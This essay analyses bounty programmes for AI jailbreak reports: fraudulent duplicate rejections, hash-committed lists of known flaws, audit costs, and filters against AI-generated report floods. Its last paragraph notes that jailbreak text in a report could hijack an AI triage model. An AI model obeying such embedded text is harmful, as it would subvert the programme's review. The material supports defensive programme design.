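A developer saves money each time it rejects a report as a duplicate. Usually nobody outside the company can see the earlier reports or the developer's internal work, so the finder has to take the developer's word. Suppose a developer falsely rejects a jailbreak report worth a $50,000 reward as a duplicate. If there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the lie, and exposure would cost $300,000 in lost reports and goodwill, lying saves $50,000 and costs $30,000 on average. Honest developers suffer too, because finders can't tell a true rejection from a false one.

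For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 bug hunters to rate 16 challenges of the work. Poor responsiveness came first, dissatisfaction with companies' decisions came second, and duplicates were also among the top five.

In interviews with 24 bug hunters, 16 recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment, usually over whether a bug counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight said programme managers misunderstood reports. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying, and one said exploiting a bug becomes more attractive after a frustrating dispute. These counts don't measure how common the problems are, because each interview covered only some topics. The hunters' suspicions about companies may also be wrong.

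### Proving that a finding was already known

The simplest remedy is to show the later finder the earlier report, and some software programmes already do this. Four of the hunters told Akgul and colleagues that being added to the earlier report reassured them the company wasn't lying, even if they earned nothing. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, most reports become public 14 weeks after the fix, so a disappointed finder can check the record later.

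An AI developer can't show people a working jailbreak, but it could give the earlier report's date, the model version and a one-line summary of the technique. It should reveal no more detail than the later finder's own report contained. Otherwise, people could send vague guesses to learn what others had found.

A date doesn't help if the developer made up the earlier report or claims that its own staff found the flaw. It could guard against this suspicion by committing in advance to a list of known issues, using the kind of hash that Charlie Miller published to prove he had an exploit:

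1. Before the programme opens, the developer writes a separate record of each known flaw, including a prompt that demonstrates it.
2. It adds a long random string to each record, so that nobody can identify a record by hashing likely prompts.
3. It publishes the hash of each record with the date, and adds new hashes every week.
4. When it rejects a report as already known, it gives the matching record and random string to an outside judge, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

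This is still a proposal for AI bounties. Smart-contract contests can refer to public audit reports instead, but a public list of unfixed jailbreaks would help attackers.

A matching hash proves that the record existed on that date, but not that it describes the same flaw. A developer could fill its list with vague entries such as "the model sometimes answers dangerous questions". The judge should therefore run the recorded prompt on the model version from that date, then apply the programme's test for sameness. An entry should also expire if the developer does nothing about it for, say, 90 days. Six interviewees blamed duplicates on companies that were slow to patch.

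Google treats a Chrome bug as known if its own automated testing finds it within 48 hours of an outsider's report. The wording appears to include the two days after the report arrives, so a finder could lose a reward because Google found the bug later. An AI developer should treat a flaw as already known only if it had recorded the flaw before the report arrived, or at least keep the people running internal tests from seeing new submissions.

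Smart-contract contests already use judges. Bounty platforms offer mediation but generally can't overrule the company. Eight of the hunters interviewed described mediation negatively and five described it positively. Four thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them. Akgul and colleagues propose that platforms publish the outcomes of mediation, take over more payment decisions, or buy insurance that pays a hunter when a company refuses to accept the result.

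A judge can check a random sample of rejections instead of reviewing them all. If a developer rejects 40 reports as duplicates in a year, and a judge spends two hours on each of ten chosen at random, the audit costs $3,000 at $150 an hour. In the earlier example, a 25% chance of exposure raises the average cost of a false rejection to $75,000, which is more than the developer would gain by lying. The judge would need clearance to read dangerous material, and someone other than the developer should choose the sample.

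Finders also need a way to appeal. Google lets Chrome reporters ask by email for the reward amount to be reconsidered, but the request goes back to the programme. Finders would have more reason to trust an appeal heard by someone who didn't make the first decision. Unlimited free appeals would be expensive to review, though, because someone who used AI to write a false report can also use it to write an appeal. A programme could limit each person to one unsuccessful appeal a year.

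### What each valid finding costs to check

If a programme receives 1,000 reports, 5% are valid and each takes $100 to check, it spends $100,000 to identify 50 valid findings. That is $2,000 per valid finding before it pays any reward. In general:

cost per valid finding = cost per check / share of reports that are valid

Biology jailbreaks can cost more to check because an expert has to read them. The last column assumes four hours of that expert's time at $150 an hour.

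| Share of reports that are valid | Cost per valid finding at $100 a check | Cost per valid finding at $600 a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| 15% | $667 | $4,000 |
| 25% | $400 | $2,400 |
| 50% | $200 | $1,200 |

Duplicates raise the cost further. If 20 of the 50 valid reports describe flaws that others have already reported, the programme has spent $100,000 to learn about 30 flaws, or about $3,333 each.

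AI changes these figures mainly by making reports cheap to write. If a report takes $50 of someone's time and the reward is $500, it is worth sending only if the chance of payment is at least 10%. If an AI tool cuts the cost to 50 cents, a 0.1% chance is enough. A programme that received only reports with a 0.1% chance of being valid would spend $100,000 on checking for every valid one.

### How software programmes responded in 2026

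The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January. They started the bounty program with HackerOne in April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The Stack reports that the program led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the developers blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

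The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub but soon regretted it. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

Google's first step, in March, was to require stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that some AI-generated submissions had included made-up ways to trigger a bug or described bugs with little effect on security.

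The new requirement didn't solve the problem. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that programme, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) adds that Google will give an update in early 2027 and has directed researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

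For Chrome, Google changed the rewards instead. In May it cut the base payment for memory-safety bugs to $500, with more for bugs that were easier to reach or exploit. Researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of their former size. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google said that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it wanted short reports with a reproducer. Google still expected its total payments across all programmes to exceed the record $17.1 million it had paid in 2025.

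Google partly reversed the Chrome cuts on October 13. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* that the base payment for memory corruption rose to $2,000, with up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs.

Lowering rewards is a weak defence against low-effort false reports, as it is against staged findings, because serious researchers would leave before careless senders stopped. A better reason to lower base rewards is to avoid overpaying for bugs that the company's own tools can find, while keeping higher payments for the rest.

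Other companies restricted who could report or how much. By July, GitHub had split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). By August, Apple had capped open reports because unvalidated AI findings were filling its review queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). The cap raised concerns that credible reports would have to wait.

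### Telling false reports from valid duplicates

The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, also paused new submissions in the spring. SecurityWeek attributes the pause to an influx of AI-assisted research and describes a wider problem of organisations receiving more reports than they can handle. That problem can remain even if every report is correct, because someone still has to match the duplicates and fix the bugs.

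Reports to curl later improved in quality. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were inventing problems, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real ones. A project in this position may receive fewer false reports and more valid duplicates, so it needs different rules. A false report usually means the sender didn't check their work, while someone who sends a valid duplicate may have checked everything and had no way to know about the earlier report.

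A programme should therefore never count a valid duplicate against the finder. Suppose Carla submits ten reports: four new findings, four duplicates and two false alarms. Her accuracy is 80% if duplicates count as valid and 40% if they don't. If a programme requires 50% accuracy, counting duplicates as invalid would exclude her, mostly for being late. It would also give the developer another way to abuse its control over which reports count as duplicates.

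To reduce false reports, the developer should require stricter evidence or penalize careless senders. To reduce duplicates, it can fix flaws faster, search with the common AI tools before outsiders do, and publish general descriptions of what it already knows.

### Giving finders a reason to check their work

False reports were a problem before chatbots existed. Bugcrowd reported that 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes between 2013 and mid-2015 were invalid, according to *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016). HackerOne's share was 54% before it limited who could submit and how often, and about 25% afterwards. These are the platforms' own figures, and the limits may also have kept out some valid reports.

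Their model starts from the fact that an ordinary bounty pays nothing for checking. Suppose a tool gives Asha 20 possible flaws, of which four are real, and checking each takes $30 of her time. If she sends all 20, she gets paid for the four real ones. Checking all 20 first would cost her $600 and earn her nothing extra, so she sends them unchecked. If each report costs the developer $100 to review, the developer spends $1,600 on the 16 false ones.

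Now suppose the developer deducts $50 from her earnings for each false report. A possible flaw has an 80% chance of being false, so checking it saves her $40 on average and costs $30. She checks all 20 and submits only the real ones. The developer could add $150 to each of her four rewards to cover her time and still come out $1,000 ahead. In general, checking pays for the finder if:

deduction × chance that the finding is false > cost of checking it

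Laszka and colleagues call this a validation reward and compare it with two limits that HackerOne already used. One admits only people whose reports are accurate enough, and the other caps how many reports each person can send. They measure each policy by the value of valid reports minus the organisation's spending on rewards and checking.

| Policy | Gain if everyone checks equally well | Gain if some people are worse at checking |
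|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Submission cap | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% |

The validation reward does best in the mixed group because each person can check as much as is worthwhile for them. With a 50% accuracy threshold, someone with Asha's 20 possible flaws has to check about 15 of them, even if they are slow at it. If each check takes $60 of Ben's time, that would cost him $900, and he might give up. The submission cap was the easiest policy to get wrong, since a limit that was slightly too tight suppressed useful work. None of the policies helped when the bounty was too low.

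The percentages come from invented productivity curves, so the ranking is more informative than the exact gains. The model also assumes that finding possible flaws takes effort, which is less true now. And a developer can deduct money only from people who have earned some, so someone who sends 1,000 false reports and no valid ones loses nothing.

### Choosing filters for jailbreak reports

Every filter also keeps out some people with real findings.

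| Filter | Who it can shut out | Use for jailbreak reports |
|---|---|---|
| Submission cap | Productive finders, especially when reviews are slow | Useful if urgent reports can bypass it |
| Accuracy or reputation threshold | Newcomers | Suits private programmes with a public way in |
| Deposit | People with little money or who need to stay anonymous | Poor as a condition for reporting |
| Required reproduction | Ordinary users without full logs | The best first filter |
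| Required patch | Anyone without access to the system's internals | Unsuitable for closed models |
| AI triage | People whose reports the AI misreads | Useful for sorting, risky for rejecting |

The number of reports a person can submit under a cap on open reports depends on how quickly the company reviews them. If each person can have five reports open, they can submit about 60 a year when a review takes 30 days, but only about 20 when it takes 90. A person who has used all five places on minor jailbreaks might then discover a universal one, so the programme should let them replace a waiting report. Caps also tempt people to open extra accounts, so they are easier to enforce in a programme that checks identities.

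Reputation thresholds are hardest on newcomers. Hunters told Akgul and colleagues that companies may not take them seriously without a reputation, yet they need accepted reports to build one. A record in software security may also be a poor guide to someone's skill with jailbreaks. Unclear rules add to the problem with reputation scores, because a finder may not know whether a jailbreak counts. Piao and colleagues found that 44% of AI vendors accepted vulnerability reports without mentioning AI flaws. A public tier and a private tier, as at GitHub, could let newcomers earn an invitation to the private one.

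Stuart Schechter, who also proposed the rising reward, suggested charging reporters for the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had adopted this because it would keep many people from reporting. A refundable deposit is milder and discourages cheap false reports far better than a reward cut. If the reward is $500 and a report costs 50 cents to write, sending it is worthwhile with just over a 0.1% chance of success. A $20 deposit that the sender loses if the report is false raises that threshold to about 4%.

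But $20 is a lot for some finders. Of the 115 people in the larger survey who gave their yearly income from bounties, 33 earned less than $999. A deposit also gives the developer another reason to reject reports, unless lost deposits go to somebody else. The programme would have to return deposits for valid duplicates and accept tips about dangerous behaviour without a deposit.

Requiring reproduction works well for jailbreaks because the developer can run the submitted prompt automatically. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 50 of them valid, and each costs $100 for a person to check or $1 to test automatically. If the automatic test removes 900 of the 950 false reports and keeps all the valid ones, people need to check only 100. The total cost falls from $100,000 to $11,000, or $220 per valid finding. The developer should also have someone check a random sample of the rejected reports, because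 an unreliable jailbreak may fail the test by chance. Checking 50 of them would add $5,000.

Google also encourages Android researchers to propose patches, and its Chrome programme has paid bonuses of $500 to $2,000 for patches it uses. An outsider can't retrain a closed model, so a jailbreak programme can't reasonably require a fix. It could instead pay extra for close variants of the jailbreak that help the developer test a fix.

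AI can do some of the remaining work. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using Gemini to automate finding, triaging and patching Chrome bugs. Jailbreak reports are harder to automate because they contain text written to make a model ignore its instructions, and that text may also work on the model reading the report. That model may also refuse to assess dangerous answers. A developer can use AI to group similar reports and put the most urgent first, but the model shouldn't be able to close a report or approve a payment on its own.
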